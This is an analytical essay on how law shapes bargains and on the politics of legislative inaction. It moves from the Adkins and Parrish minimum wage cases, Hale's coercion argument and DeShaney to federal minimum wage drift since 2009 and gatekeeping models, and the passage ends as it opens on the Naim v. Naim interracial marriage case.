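The Court later applied similar reasoning to pay. In 1918 Congress had set up a board to fix minimum wages for women in the District of Columbia. A children's hospital that paid some women less than the minimum challenged the law. Lyons, a 21-year-old elevator operator who had earned $35 a month and two meals a day at a hotel, also challenged it. The hotel wanted to keep her but dismissed her because of the board's order, and she said she could not find another job as good.

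In *Adkins v. Children's Hospital* (1923), Justice George Sutherland agreed with both challengers, writing for the Supreme Court that freedom of contract was "the general rule and restraint the exception". To the extent that the minimum wage exceeded the fair value of the work, he wrote, it was "a compulsory exaction from the employer" to support a poor person. He reasoned that an employer who paid a fair price for work was no more responsible for the worker's poverty than a grocer was for a customer's hunger. The burden of supporting the worker, if it belonged to anybody, belonged to society as a whole.

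Employers gained from this ruling, and so did Lyons, who could again offer to work on her old terms. Women who would have kept their jobs at the higher wage lost out. Sutherland thought that in a depression, less capable workers might be unable to find work at the minimum wage. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, dissenting, accepted that economists could dispute the law's effects, but thought judges should not strike down laws because they found the economics unsound.

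### Hale's argument about property

Five months after *Adkins*, the Columbia law professor Robert Hale attacked the idea that government can stay out of private bargains. Hale (1923), in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State*, was reviewing a book by the economist Thomas Nixon Carver, who wanted government to prevent private compulsion and otherwise mostly leave industry alone. Hale's argument runs as follows:

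1. When government protects property, it does more than stop violence. It also forces people to leave alone things that they could use peacefully.
2. An owner can lift this prohibition for anyone, and can ask for something in return. A buyer pays five cents for legal permission to eat a particular bag of peanuts.
3. A person with no money must eat, but other people own the food. They also own the land needed to grow more, and the equipment needed to make goods for sale.
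4. Such a person therefore has to accept some owner's terms, usually by working for wages. The worker may be able to refuse any one employer, but the law of property makes it very hard to refuse them all.
5. Workers can press employers in turn by withholding their labour, and customers can do so by withholding their money. Fear of losing workers is one reason employers pay more than bare subsistence.
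6. Incomes therefore depend on how much harm each person can do to others by withholding something, and the law settles much of what each person has to withhold.

Under contract law, a person may refuse to work or to hire, but anyone who makes a binding agreement and then fails to perform it is liable in court. Hale pointed out that a breach of contract is usually a failure to do something, although lawyers speak of "committing" a breach as if it were an act.

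A property rule can change a wage. Suppose a farmer owns a working farm with an idle field beside it, and a labourer's work would add $20 a day to what the farm produces. Under one rule, the farmer may keep everyone off the idle field, and a labourer who turns down the job can earn only $2 a day from odd jobs. Under another rule, anyone may grow food on idle land, and the labourer could grow $10 worth a day there. Assume that the farmer and the labourer split the gains from any deal evenly.

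| Property rule | Labourer's income without a deal | Gain from a deal | Daily wage | Farmer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The farmer may close the idle field | $2 | $18 | $11 | $9 |
| Anyone may farm the idle field | $10 | $10 | $15 | $5 |

The government sets no wage under either rule, but under the first it will remove the labourer from the idle field, and under the second it will stop the farmer from removing the labourer. The $4 difference in pay comes from that choice of rule. A legislature could also keep the first rule and raise the wage to $15 by enacting a minimum wage, which would alter a bargain that the law had already shaped.

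The same figures show why a legislature cannot use Hale's argument to decide what to do. If the minimum were $21, the farmer would lose money by hiring the labourer, who would go back to earning $2 from odd jobs. Lyons complained of much the same thing.

Hale deliberately used "coercion" without moral judgement. He accepted that some unequal incomes encourage people to produce things that benefit others, and he thought that moving control of a factory from its owner to public officials or a union would only transfer the power to constrain people. Bleeding Heart Libertarian's *Are Markets Coercive?* observes that progressive legal scholars and post-liberal conservatives both now quote Hale to indict capitalism. His text gives them limited support, since he held that communism could not be said to involve less coercion than Carver's scheme. His argument removes the claim that leaving wages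 alone keeps government out, but it does not remove other defences of leaving them alone, such as the risk to jobs.

### A subsidy or an exaction

Hale's argument also only partly answers Sutherland. If property law helps explain why a chambermaid has to accept a low wage, every owner of land, food or equipment has some part in her situation. His argument does not show why her own employer should make up the difference.

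Elsie Parrish, a chambermaid at the Cascadian Hotel in Wenatchee, Washington, started in 1933 at 22½ cents an hour, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money (2018). She was earning 25 cents when the hotel discharged her in 1935, according to EBSCO. The state's minimum for women was $14.50 for a 48-hour week, or about 30 cents an hour, so a full week at her starting rate paid $3.70 less than the minimum. She sued for $216.19 in back pay, and the hotel offered $17.

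Washington had enacted its minimum wage law in 1913 and never repealed it. The status quo favoured Parrish if the term means the existing rule, but favoured the hotel if it means the existing outcome, which was the wage the hotel was actually paying. Judges still disagree about which a temporary court order should preserve.

The Supreme Court had twice before left the main constitutional question unsettled, with opposite results for workers. In 1917 the justices divided equally over Oregon's similar law. The tie affirmed the judgment of Oregon's highest court, which had upheld the law, so it stayed in effect.

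The other case, in 1936, concerned Joseph Tipaldo, the manager of a Brooklyn laundry. According to *New Deal Minimum Wage Cases*, Tipaldo paid nine employees $10 a week. When New York set a minimum of $14.88, he made them hand back the difference. New York's highest court held the law invalid, and the Supreme Court affirmed by five votes to four. The majority declined to reconsider *Adkins* because the petitioner had asked the Court only to distinguish that case, not to overrule it.

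Both ties preserved the state court victories, labour's in Oregon and an employer's in New York, so declining to settle the question favoured whichever side had already won. Another tie in 1937 would have helped Parrish, who had won in Washington's highest court.

In *West Coast Hotel Co. v. Parrish*, the Supreme Court overruled *Adkins* and upheld the law, and Congress enacted a federal minimum wage the following year. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes mainly argued that a legislature may protect women's health and consider their weak bargaining power. He gave as an "additional and compelling" reason that taxpayers make up the difference through relief when wages fall below the cost of living, and that the community need not provide "what is in effect a subsidy for unconscionable employers".

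Sutherland's "exaction" and Hughes's "subsidy" can describe the same money. Suppose a woman needs $14.50 a week to live on and her employer pays $10.80. If the starting point is the agreed wage, a law that makes the employer pay another $3.70 takes money from the employer. If the starting point is a duty to cover workers' living costs, the employer already owes that $3.70, and relief that fills the gap pays the employer's debt. Lawyers call this the baseline problem. The figures cannot settle it because the two sides disagree about what employers owe.

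In a plainer economic sense, relief is also a "subsidy" to employers if it lets them pay less than they otherwise would. Whether it does depends on who receives it. In the farm example, with the idle field closed, $4 a day for people without work would raise the wage from $11 to $13, because the labourer could better afford to refuse the job. The same $4 paid only to people in work would let the wage fall to $9, and the farmer would gain $2 of it. Hughes had no evidence about which effect relief had in Washington. He noted that nobody had filed a factual brief, and he relied on common knowledge about the demand for relief during the Depression.

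### Sunstein's status quo neutrality

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the baseline problem central to the interpretation of these cases in his 1987 article "Lochner's Legacy". He argued that the *Lochner* majority's main error was to treat market bargaining under the common law (the judge-made rules of property, contract and injury) as part of nature, so that laws seemed neutral if they left those bargains alone and suspect if they changed who gained from them. Earlier critics had usually accused the majority of judicial activism, meaning that the justices substituted their own preferences for the legislature's.

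In *The Partial Constitution* (1993), Sunstein called this belief "status quo neutrality", where the status quo is the existing distribution of wealth, rights and opportunities. Maggs's review, *Yet Still Partial to It* (1994), quotes the book's central claim: "[r]espect for existing distributions is neutral only if existing distributions are themselves neutral." Maggs found much of the book convincing but doubted that the Court favoured the status quo, since in recent decades it had changed police practices, ended prayer in public institutions and ordered cities to bus children to new schools. These examples count more against Sunstein's picture of the modern Court than against his reading of *Lochner*.

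The legal historian David Bernstein challenged that reading directly. Bernstein (2003), in *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy*, rejected three of Sunstein's historical claims as "demonstrably incorrect":

- The justices thought the common law was part of nature.
- They wanted to protect a "natural" distribution of wealth from redistribution.
- The Court abandoned *Lochner* because it recognized that government inaction was the wrong baseline.

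The Court's rulings give Bernstein considerable support on the last two points. Before *Adkins*, the Court had upheld limits on miners' and women's hours, an overtime law, temporary rent controls, and workers' compensation laws, which make employers pay for injuries at work. Justices determined to protect the existing distribution of wealth would hardly have approved all of these. At the end of the era, Hughes wrote mostly about the legislature's authority to protect workers and did not discuss how property law affects wages.

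In *Lochnering*, Sunstein (2003) conceded that "Lochner's Legacy" was not a work of legal history and called Bernstein's article extremely valuable. But he replied that Bernstein had not adequately specified how the Court understood the police power, and that this understanding was closely connected with common law baselines. *Adkins* partly supports him. Sutherland could call the minimum wage an exaction only by comparing it with the "fair value" of the work, and he explained fair value by analogy with buying food from a butcher or grocer. On Hale's account, property law helps set those prices too.

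Other historians trace the rulings to a long-standing hostility to laws that favour one class. Mayer's *The Myth of "Laissez-Faire Constitutionalism"* describes this explanation as part of a wider revision of the old view that judges of the period were serving rich capitalists. But a judge who objects to favouritism still needs a baseline to determine whether an hours law gives bakers an advantage over bakery owners or reduces an advantage the owners already had.

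If the revisionists are right about motives, the judges may have intended their rulings to be neutral, but the rulings still left some employers and workers better off and others worse off. Hale's point about how property law shapes wages does not depend on what Peckham or Sutherland believed about nature.

### Doing harm and allowing it

If government is always acting, it may seem that officials never merely allow harm. This would erase the distinction between doing harm and allowing it, which most people rely on. Many people think pushing a man into a river is worse than failing to throw him a rope, even if he drowns either way.

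Hale's argument rests on things that officials do, such as evicting trespassers and punishing theft, so it is compatible with a distinction between acting and failing to act. Hale also thought that ordinary speech hides many failures to act. In his example, a driver who runs someone over did nothing wrong by starting the car but is liable for failing to stop it. But the driver had set the car in motion, so the example leaves room for the idea that people have special duties regarding dangers they create.

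The Supreme Court relied on that idea in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989). Joshua DeShaney, born in 1979, lived with his father, who beat him. According to LSU Law's *DeShaney v. Winnebago County Dept. of Soc. Serv*, his mother asked for help many times without result, and a final beating left Joshua with permanent brain damage. Local officials had received complaints and, in the Court's words, "had reason to believe" them, but they left him in his father's custody. Joshua's side argued that this failure deprived him of liberty without due process of law.

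The Court disagreed. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that although the state may have known of the dangers Joshua faced, it "played no part in their creation" and did nothing to make him more vulnerable to them. According to Casebriefs, a constitutional duty to protect someone comes from restricting that person's freedom, as a prison does, rather than from knowing about the danger. Officials who acted too soon might also have faced a charge of intruding on the relationship between parent and child. Rehnquist allowed that Joshua might have a remedy under Wisconsin negligence law.

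The three dissenters thought the state had done more than stand by. The encyclopedia entry *Deshaney v. Winnebago County Department of Social Services* reports Justice William Brennan's argument that Wisconsin had encouraged citizens to rely on the department it set up to protect children like Joshua. Justice Harry Blackmun objected to drawing such a formal line between action and inaction. By Hale's reasoning, the state also acted through the law, which gave the father custody and stopped a worried neighbour from taking the boy away.

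Defenders of the distinction can still point to a difference between this case and the wage cases. When a farmer orders a labourer off an idle field, the state authorizes the order and will enforce it, whereas the beatings were crimes under Wisconsin law that the state's officials failed to prevent. Defenders can therefore accept that the state helps set wages through property law and still hold that Joshua's father, not the state, injured him.

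In *The State Action Principle and Its Critics*, the legal scholars Lillian BeVier and John Harrison (2010) defend a related distinction between private and government choices. They imagine a landowner who refuses to let a neighbour take a shortcut because the neighbour is wearing an offensive political button. The government could not close a public path to people with that opinion, yet it will enforce the landowner's refusal. BeVier and Harrison concede that this enforcement is an act of the state. They deny that it subjects the landowner's choice to the constitutional rules that bind government, because private people act on their own behalf while officials act on behalf of others.

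Their position is compatible with much of what Hale and Sunstein say. Sunstein's *State Action is Always Present* (2002) argues that whether a country should guarantee social and economic rights in its constitution is a question about the merits of those rights, which can't be answered by showing that the state has acted.

The claim that inaction has effects is different from the claim that it is as blameworthy as action. The first is about cause and requires a counterfactual, in this case that Joshua would probably have escaped the last beating if officials had removed him. The second also depends on what the officials knew, what they could have done, what the drawbacks would have been and whose job it was. Officials who were responsible for protecting children and had reason to believe Joshua was in danger deserve serious blame, even if the Constitution gave him no claim against them.

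Blame is harder to assign in the wage cases. A legislator who votes against a minimum wage for fear that workers like Lyons will lose their jobs also helps keep chambermaids like Parrish on low pay. The chambermaids can see their low pay as an effect of that vote without thinking the legislator as guilty as an employer who steals their wages.

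## The federal minimum wage in Congress since 2009

The Fair Labor Standards Act, which created the federal minimum wage in 1938, sets the wage in dollars and does not adjust it for rising prices, so Congress has to pass a new law whenever it wants the wage to keep up with them. Bradley (2015), in *The Federal Minimum Wage*, counts 22 increases since 1938. Congress passed the most recent increases in 2007, and the last of them brought the minimum to $7.25 an hour in July 2009. The wage has not risen since, which is the longest it has gone without an increase.

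When Congress does nothing, it preserves the existing rule, a minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, but not what that wage will buy. In Elsie Parrish's case, the existing outcome differed from the existing rule because her hotel was breaking the law. Here the difference comes from inflation, which shrinks the law's effect even if every employer obeys it.

### What $7.25 buys

The federal minimum wage lost 36 percent of its purchasing power between July 2009, when the current rate took effect, and August 2026. Over that period, the federal price index for urban wage earners rose from 210.526, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Inflation and the Real Minimum Wage*, to 328.481, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026). An hour's pay at the minimum now buys what $4.65 bought in July 2009, and the rate would have to be about $11.31 to have kept up with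 prices. Much of the loss is recent. Prices rose 22 percent in the five years to October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer prices up 22.0 percent over 5 years ending October 2026*, enough to cut the value of any fixed wage by 18 percent.

Other estimates are a little lower. The Economic Policy Institute's *Setting high standards for a federal minimum wage* puts the loss at 30 percent, although the institute campaigns for a much higher minimum. The choice of index explains much of the gap. Zipperer, in *After the longest period in history without an increase*, used the chained price index for the institute's series, which rises more slowly because it allows for shoppers switching to cheaper goods.

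Inflation had eroded the minimum wage before. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *The Minimum Wage* reports that its real value fell 30 percent during the 1980s and 20 percent between the mid-1990s and 2007. Congress eventually ended both declines by raising the wage.

### States that acted on their own

A state may set a higher minimum wage than the federal one but not a lower one, and many states let their cities and counties set minimums above the state's. In January 2010, 36 states used the federal rate. Now 20 do, while 30 states and the District of Columbia have higher minimums. Washington has the highest state minimum, at $17.13.

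The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank whose authors would prefer no minimum wage, argues that these laws make the "frozen" wage a myth. It averaged the minimum wages that apply in each place, weighted by working-age population. This average rose from $7.45 in January 2010 to $12.13 in January 2026, an increase of about 8 percent after inflation. Now 41.1 percent of working-age Americans live where the minimum is at least $15, more than the 37.5 percent who live where it is $7.25.

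Without California, New York, Washington state and the District of Columbia, the average falls to $10.85, roughly equal to $7.25 in January 2010 after adjusting for inflation. Some of the remaining states are well ahead of inflation, so others must be well behind. The Economic Policy Institute counts about 55 million workers in the 20 states where the minimum wage is $7.25. They are almost twice as likely as workers in the rest of the country to earn less than $15 an hour.

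Few workers earn the federal minimum of $7.25 an hour, because market wages have risen past it. In 2024, 843,000 people, about 1 percent of hourly workers, received the federal minimum or less, compared with 13 percent in 1979.

### Drift

Political scientists call this drift, which occurs when a policy's text stays the same but its effects change with circumstances. Jacob Hacker of Yale developed the concept while studying American social programmes. Scholars had observed that politicians rarely managed to cut these programmes. In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, Hacker (2004) agreed that most had survived, but argued that they protected people less and less as the economy and families changed.

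Drift is useful to people who dislike a popular law but cannot repeal it. Discussing Hacker's work in *Layering and Drift*, Farrell (2005) explains that bills in the United States can be stopped at so many points that abolishing a large programme is extremely difficult. The same obstacles stop anyone from updating it. Opponents of the minimum wage could never win a vote to cut it by a third, but inflation has cut its real value by that much without one.

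*The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker 2020) distinguishes between cases in which those who benefit from drift intentionally block an update and cases in which lawmakers lack a large enough coalition or give priority to something else. Both have happened to the minimum wage. Democrats and their allies held 60 Senate seats for several months from July 2009, enough to overcome united Republican opposition, but the wage had just gone up and they spent those months largely on health care.

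Drift can also help either the left or the right, depending on how existing law operates when prices or incomes change. Galvin and Hacker count federal disability insurance as a case in which drift expanded a programme. Before 1985, Congress fixed income tax brackets in dollars, so inflation pushed Americans into higher brackets and the government collected more tax without a vote to raise it.

Legislators can decide in advance what effect later inaction will have. Nineteen states and the District of Columbia tie their minimum wages to inflation. If Congress had done so in 2007, its inaction since would have preserved the wage's purchasing power, and employers who wanted to reduce it would have needed 60 votes in the Senate. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Minimum Wage* notes that Congress has considered indexing at various times without adopting it. One argument against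 indexing is that automatic increases might lead Congress to review the law less often.

### How the bills died

A bill in the House of Representatives normally goes to a committee, whose chair decides whether to hold a hearing and a vote. If the committee approves it, the majority party's leaders decide whether it reaches the floor. In the Senate, the majority leader largely controls the schedule, and most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to support cloture, the vote that ends debate. The Senate may need those 60 votes even to begin considering a bill. Each of these people or groups can act as a gatekeeper and stop a bill from reaching a final vote.

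| Year | Proposed minimum | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $10.10 over three years | The Senate voted 54–42 to take up the bill, short of 60 |
| 2019 | $15 by 2025 | The House passed it 231–199, and Senate leaders never brought it up |
| 2021 | $15 by 2025 | The Senate rejected it 42–58 as an amendment to a budget bill |
| 2025 | $17 over five years | Congress took no action |
| 2026 | $25 by 2031 for large employers | No House committee hearing by November |

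Senators debated the minimum wage openly in 2014. In the Congressional Record's *The Minimum Wage* (2014), Senator Bob Casey, a supporter, called the cloture vote a "first hurdle". The Republican whip, John Cornyn, objected in the Congressional Record's *Minimum Wage Fairness Act* (2014) to the federal government setting wages for restaurants and small businesses. Winning the cloture vote would probably not have produced a law because, as PBS reported, the Republicans who ran the House were unlikely to let it debate the subject that year.

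In 2021 Democrats tried to avoid the 60-vote threshold by putting the increase in a pandemic relief bill, under a budget procedure that requires only a simple majority. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, found that the wage provision did not qualify. Bernie Sanders then moved to include it anyway, and eight members of the Democratic caucus joined the Republicans in voting no. Some of them objected to the procedure or the size of the increase. Joe Manchin of West Virginia, for example, had said he would support $11.

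The 2026 Living Wage for All Act went to the House Committee on Education and Workforce in April. Hooson (2026), in *Map compares US states' minimum wage as changes proposed*, reports that the bill will expire with the current Congress in January unless lawmakers pass it first. Democrats won both chambers in November, so different people will soon control the House's agenda. But Stanton (2026), in *Jeffries says minimum wage must "be raised"*, puts the Democrats' likely Senate total at between 54 and 56 seats, so they would still need Republican votes.

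### The gatekeeping model

In a simple model, one gatekeeper can keep a policy in place while a majority grows steadily less happy with it. Arthur Denzau and Robert Mackay analysed this kind of gatekeeping in *Gatekeeping and Monopoly Power of Committees* (1983).

A line from 0 to 100 can represent every possible policy, where a higher number means a minimum wage with more purchasing power. Each legislator has a favourite point and prefers policies closer to it. In this example, the median legislator, with as many colleagues above as below, wants 60, and the gatekeeper wants 40.

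1. If the gatekeeper releases a bill, any member can propose an amendment. The members amend it to 60, because 60 beats every alternative in a majority vote. Against a lower figure, the median member and everyone above vote for 60. Against a higher one, the median member and everyone below do.
2. The gatekeeper therefore has to choose between the existing policy and 60, and cannot get 40 by releasing a bill.
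3. A policy of 60 is 20 points from what the gatekeeper wants. The gatekeeper blocks the bill if the existing policy is less than 20 points from 40, which means anywhere between 20 and 60.

Now suppose the existing policy is 50 and inflation reduces it to 30.

| Existing policy | Gatekeeper's distance from it | Median member's distance from it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 10 | Blocked |
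| 30 | 10 | 30 | Blocked |
| 10 | 30 | 50 | Released, and amended to 60 |

The gatekeeper is exactly as well off at 30 as at 50, and has no more reason to release a bill. The median member's distance from the policy has tripled from 10 to 30, without a vote or any new action by the gatekeeper.

The last row shows that drift can end. Once inflation pushes the policy below 20, the gatekeeper prefers even the median member's bill to doing nothing, and policy jumps to 60. The model therefore predicts long periods of no change with occasional large corrections.

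These results depend on the rules of the imaginary legislature, and Congress often works differently. Suppose members must accept or reject the gatekeeper's bill without amending it. With policy at 30, the gatekeeper offers 40, and the median member, who prefers 60, accepts because 40 is closer than 30. The gatekeeper then blocks bills only when policy is between 40 and 60. A gatekeeper with more control over the content of bills has less reason to keep them off the floor, so the legislature partly corrects drift, but it moves policy to the level the gatekeeper prefers.

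Another assumption of the model is that nobody can get around the gatekeeper. In the House, a majority of 218 members can force a vote by signing a discharge petition. CBS News' *House passes pro-union bill after 20 Republicans defy party* counted seven petitions that had reached 218 signatures by June 2026 in the current Congress. If signing were effortless, policy would always move to 60, the median member's ideal. But members of the majority party who sign are defying their own leaders. Suppose the median member dislikes doing so as much as 20 points of distance from the ideal. At 50, policy is 10 points away, and the member tolerates it. At 30, it is 30 points away, and a petition becomes worthwhile. Drift then weakens the gatekeeper well before policy falls to 20.

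The Senate's 60-vote threshold works differently from a single chair's veto. Suppose senators are ranked from most to least willing to raise the wage, and the sixtieth wants 40. If current policy is 30, that senator would reject a bill for 60, because it is 20 points from 40 while current policy is only 10 points away, but would accept any increase up to 50. The 60-vote rule by itself therefore leaves room for a small increase. If none passes, there must be other reasons, such as a House gatekeeper or sponsors who would rather campaign for a large increase than settle for a small one.

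Finally, the model has only one issue, so legislators can't trade concessions on one issue for gains on another. In 2007 Congress raised the minimum wage in a law that also funded the war in Iraq and gave tax breaks to small businesses. Opponents of the increase who wanted the rest of the law had a reason to accept all of it.

The model's least certain assumption, when applied to the minimum wage, is that the median member wants a much higher minimum than the existing one. The median House member did in 2019, but the median senator in 2021 evidently did not want $15 on the terms offered.

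### How often existing policy survives

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry, Marie Hojnacki and colleagues asked a sample of Washington lobbyists which issue they had most recently worked on, then followed the resulting 98 issues from 1999 to 2002. After four years, policy had not changed on about six issues in ten. Where it did change, the change was usually substantial, much as the gatekeeping model predicts.

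Baumgartner and colleagues also found that the side with more money and staff was only slightly more likely to get what it wanted. Wealth may matter more than this result suggests because, as they pointed out, existing policy already reflects the advantages of whoever won earlier fights. A wealthy group that is satisfied with current law only needs to prevent a change, and may gain little from spending more.

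Their method can miss policy drift. If they classify a policy as unchanged because Congress left it alone, they would count a minimum wage that loses a third of its value as stable. Their sample also consists of issues on which lobbyists were already working, so it cannot include demands that nobody dared to raise.

For *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a proposed policy change, and checked whether the government adopted the change within four years. For each question they estimated the views of people at the middle of the income distribution and of people richer than 90 percent of the population. They also scored the positions of 43 powerful interest groups and industries.

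The bias towards existing policy was strong. Even when about 80 percent of the public favoured a change, the government adopted it only about 43 percent of the time. The more famous result is that middle-income people's views had almost no effect on the outcome when the views of the affluent and interest groups were held constant. Changes that one in five affluent people supported became policy about 18 percent of the time. The figure was about 45 percent for changes that four in five supported, so the affluent also failed to get most of the changes they strongly favoured.

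Critics accept the bias towards existing policy more readily than the claim that average citizens have almost no influence. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the middle and the rich agreed on about 90 percent of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle 47 percent. In *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015), Omar Bashir argued that the statistical model behind the claim explained little of the variation in outcomes and could show almost no influence for average citizens even if they had some.

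Gilens and Page had anticipated part of this. They argued that if the two groups usually agree, ordinary people will often get what they want even in a system that responds only to the rich, but will have no way to get it when the rich change their minds. This is a fair point about influence that a win rate cannot refute. Still, the near-even split makes it hard to say that the affluent routinely defeat everyone else in open disagreements.

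The minimum wage fits the finding about existing policy well. In an August 2026 YouGov poll that Stanton cites, 68 percent of Americans supported raising it to $15 and 73 percent supported $12. Such polls show that the demand exists, which Crenson had to infer for Gary's early years. They don't measure how much the issue matters to voters when they choose a representative.

### The case for making change hard

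Defenders of rules that obstruct new laws argue that employers and workers plan on the law staying roughly the same, and that planning would be difficult if a bare majority could rewrite the law after every election. They also argue that a high voting threshold protects minorities from majorities that would do them great harm for a small benefit to themselves.

Applied to wages, the second argument is mostly about regional differences in pay. A $17 minimum would matter little in San Jose, where pay is high, but the Cato Institute projects that by 2031 it would equal 75 to 80 percent of the typical hourly wage in the hardest-hit metropolitan areas, which are mostly rural. Cato argues that a national increase would override places that have decided against raising the minimum.

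Some states have clearly decided whether to raise their minimum wage. In June 2026, Oklahoma voters rejected an increase to $15 by 2029 (Siatkowski and Ramos 2026, *Ballot provision to raise Oklahoma's minimum wage fails*). But a state legislature's inaction is weaker evidence of what residents want, because a legislature can leave the minimum wage unchanged for the same reasons as Congress. Voters in Florida, Missouri and Nebraska raised their minimums by ballot measure when Republican legislatures had not done so, and several of the states still at $7.25, including Texas and Georgia, do not let citizens put such a measure on the ballot.

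The philosopher Michael Huemer makes a more radical case. In *In Praise of Passivity*, which Econlib quotes at length, Huemer compares voters, activists and politicians to medieval doctors, whose theories were so poor that their treatments usually did harm. Society is too complex for anyone's present understanding, so political leaders should often stop trying to fix it. To the reply that an educated guess is better than nothing, Huemer gives four answers:

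- Every requirement or prohibition has certain costs, including lost freedom, punishment and the expense of enforcement, while its benefits are uncertain.
- Laws rest on threats of force, and nobody may coerce others on a mere guess that it will help.
- A government is responsible for harm it causes by intervening in a way that it is not responsible for harm it fails to prevent out of ignorance.
- A policy made in extreme ignorance is much more likely to do harm than good.

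Huemer illustrates the third answer with a stranger at a bus stop who is about to take a pill. He thinks you are responsible for what follows if you snatch the bottle away and it turns out to be heart medicine, but not if you leave her alone and the pills turn out to be poison. One Econlib reader objected that you would bear some blame if you could have stopped her, and that the absence of a law also does harm, though it is harder to see. Another asked whether the argument would also forbid governments to protect property. This is close to Hale's point that even without a minimum wage, a wage bargain rests on law.

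The argument from ignorance is weaker for the minimum wage than for most policies because economists have studied its effects so much, though they still disagree about them. Cato says most studies find that increases cost some young and unskilled workers jobs or hours. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities describes the effects on employment as slightly negative, negligible or sometimes positive. The Economic Policy Institute cites research that found no job losses in localities where the minimum was between 56 and 82 percent of the typical wage, a range that includes the figures Cato warns about. Congress would therefore hardly be acting in ignorance if it passed a modest increase, but it would be if it raised the minimum above the typical wage in some towns, as Cato projects the Living Wage for All Act would do.

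Huemer's argument also does not support what Congress has done. Passivity in Huemer's sense means less coercion, which would require repealing the minimum wage, but the rules that obstruct an increase also obstruct repeal. If caution instead means leaving people's circumstances alone, the cautious policy is to index the wage to inflation. Nobody studied the effects of a 36 percent cut in its real value and judged them safe. The argument from stability has the same difficulty, because the 60-vote threshold has kept the statute stable while letting the real value of the wage it guarantees fall.

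### Blocked bill or ordinary defeat

Most of these failures are not nondecisions under Bachrach and Baratz's 1963 definition, which covers grievances that never grow into issues. Members of Congress introduced bills, made speeches and in some years voted. Nearly all the failures could qualify under Bachrach and Baratz's wider 1970 definition, which includes thwarting open demands.

The cases differ more than either definition suggests. Sanders's 2021 amendment was an ordinary defeat because senators voted on the wage itself and most opposed it. The Senate's 2014 vote was a decision not to decide, although a minority of senators forced it on the rest. The 2026 bill comes closest to the suppression by committee that Bachrach and Baratz described, because no House member has had to vote against a $25 minimum wage or explain their opposition to it.

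Bills that nobody wrote may be nondecisions in the narrow sense. Some members might have supported a minimum of $10 or $11 but dropped the idea because they expected party leaders or 41 senators to block it. The gatekeeping model suggests that such bills are the most likely to attract a majority. To show that this happened, a researcher would need drafts or interviews with members and their staff, since the voting record would look the same if nobody had wanted a compromise.

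The effect of any one gatekeeper is also easy to exaggerate. Abolishing the Senate's 60-vote threshold would probably not have produced the increase sponsors sought in 2014, 2019 or 2021. The 2014 bill would still have faced a hostile House, Republicans held the Senate majority in 2019, and a majority of senators voted no in 2021. Without the threshold, a smaller increase might have passed in 2021, when Manchin was offering $11 and Democrats controlled both chambers and the presidency.

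Who gained or lost from Congress's inaction depends on the alternative policy. If the minimum wage had kept pace with prices since 2009, it would be about $11.31. Compared with that, inaction has benefited employers who pay less, nearly all of them in states with low minimums, along with their customers and any workers who would have lost jobs. It has hurt employees who would have kept their jobs at higher pay. The Economic Policy Institute estimates that a minimum of $12.62 today would raise the wages of about 12 million people, so the number who have lost from the lack of indexing is probably somewhat smaller. The institute estimates that its own proposal of roughly $20 by 2030 would raise the wages of 39.6 million.

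Inaction on the minimum wage has also suited the Republican position for 17 years. Most support for a large federal increase comes from Democrats, and of the 20 states at $7.25, all but New Hampshire voted for Donald Trump in 2024. But the same Senate rule has protected laws that Democrats value from Republican majorities, and the workers who would gain most from a federal increase live mainly in states that Republicans carry.

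The conflict continued after opponents blocked the federal bill. Galvin and Hacker argue that drift leads the people it harms to form new organizations and seek change in places their opponents do not control. The Fight for $15, a campaign that began with fast-food workers in 2012, did much to win higher minimums in states and cities. Those victories raised pay for millions of people but may also have made the federal wage easier to neglect, because the workers with the most influential allies no longer depend on it.

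## The Supreme Court and interracial marriage, 1955–1967

Unlike Congress, which has no legal duty to vote on a minimum wage bill, the Supreme Court was legally required to decide *Naim v. Naim*, a challenge to Virginia's ban on interracial marriage that reached it in 1955. A majority of the justices avoided the case, and the ban survived until *Loving v. Virginia* in 1967. Legal scholars have argued ever since about whether a court may decline to rule because it thinks the time is wrong.

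### The annulment

Ham Say Naim, a ship's cook born in Canton, left a British vessel in an American port in 1942 and later sailed out of Norfolk, Virginia. In April 1952 he met Ruby Lamberth, a white woman from Michigan. Virginia law barred them from marrying, so in June they drove to North Carolina to marry, because its ban on interracial marriage did not cover marriages between whites and Asians. They returned to Norfolk the same afternoon.

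The next year Ruby Naim asked a court in Portsmouth, Virginia, for a divorce on grounds of adultery or an annulment under the state's Racial Integrity Act of 1924. The Act barred white people from marrying anyone who was not white, with a narrow exception for people of part Native American descent. It also voided such marriages made in other states and punished couples who left Virginia to evade it. *Principled Expediency* (Dorr, 1998) traces the Act to eugenics, the belief that controlled breeding could improve the human race, which gave the Act's sponsors a scientific-sounding justification.

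Judge Floyd Kellam annulled the marriage because of the couple's races and did not rule on the adultery claim. The annulment released Ruby Naim from the marriage without her having to prove adultery, but Ham Say Naim's application for an immigrant visa depended on his being married to her.

The annulment suited his lawyer, David Carliner, who wanted to challenge the Act and could not have done so by appealing an ordinary divorce. Virginia's highest court upheld the annulment in 1955. One of its justices, Lemuel Smith, had voted for the Act as a state legislator. Twenty-nine states then had such bans, and only California's highest court, in 1948, had held one unconstitutional.

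### An appeal the justices had to hear

Under a 1925 law, most cases reached the Supreme Court by a petition for certiorari, which the justices could refuse for any reason. But if a state's highest court had upheld a state law against a constitutional challenge, the losing party could appeal, and the justices had to decide the case unless it raised no substantial federal question.

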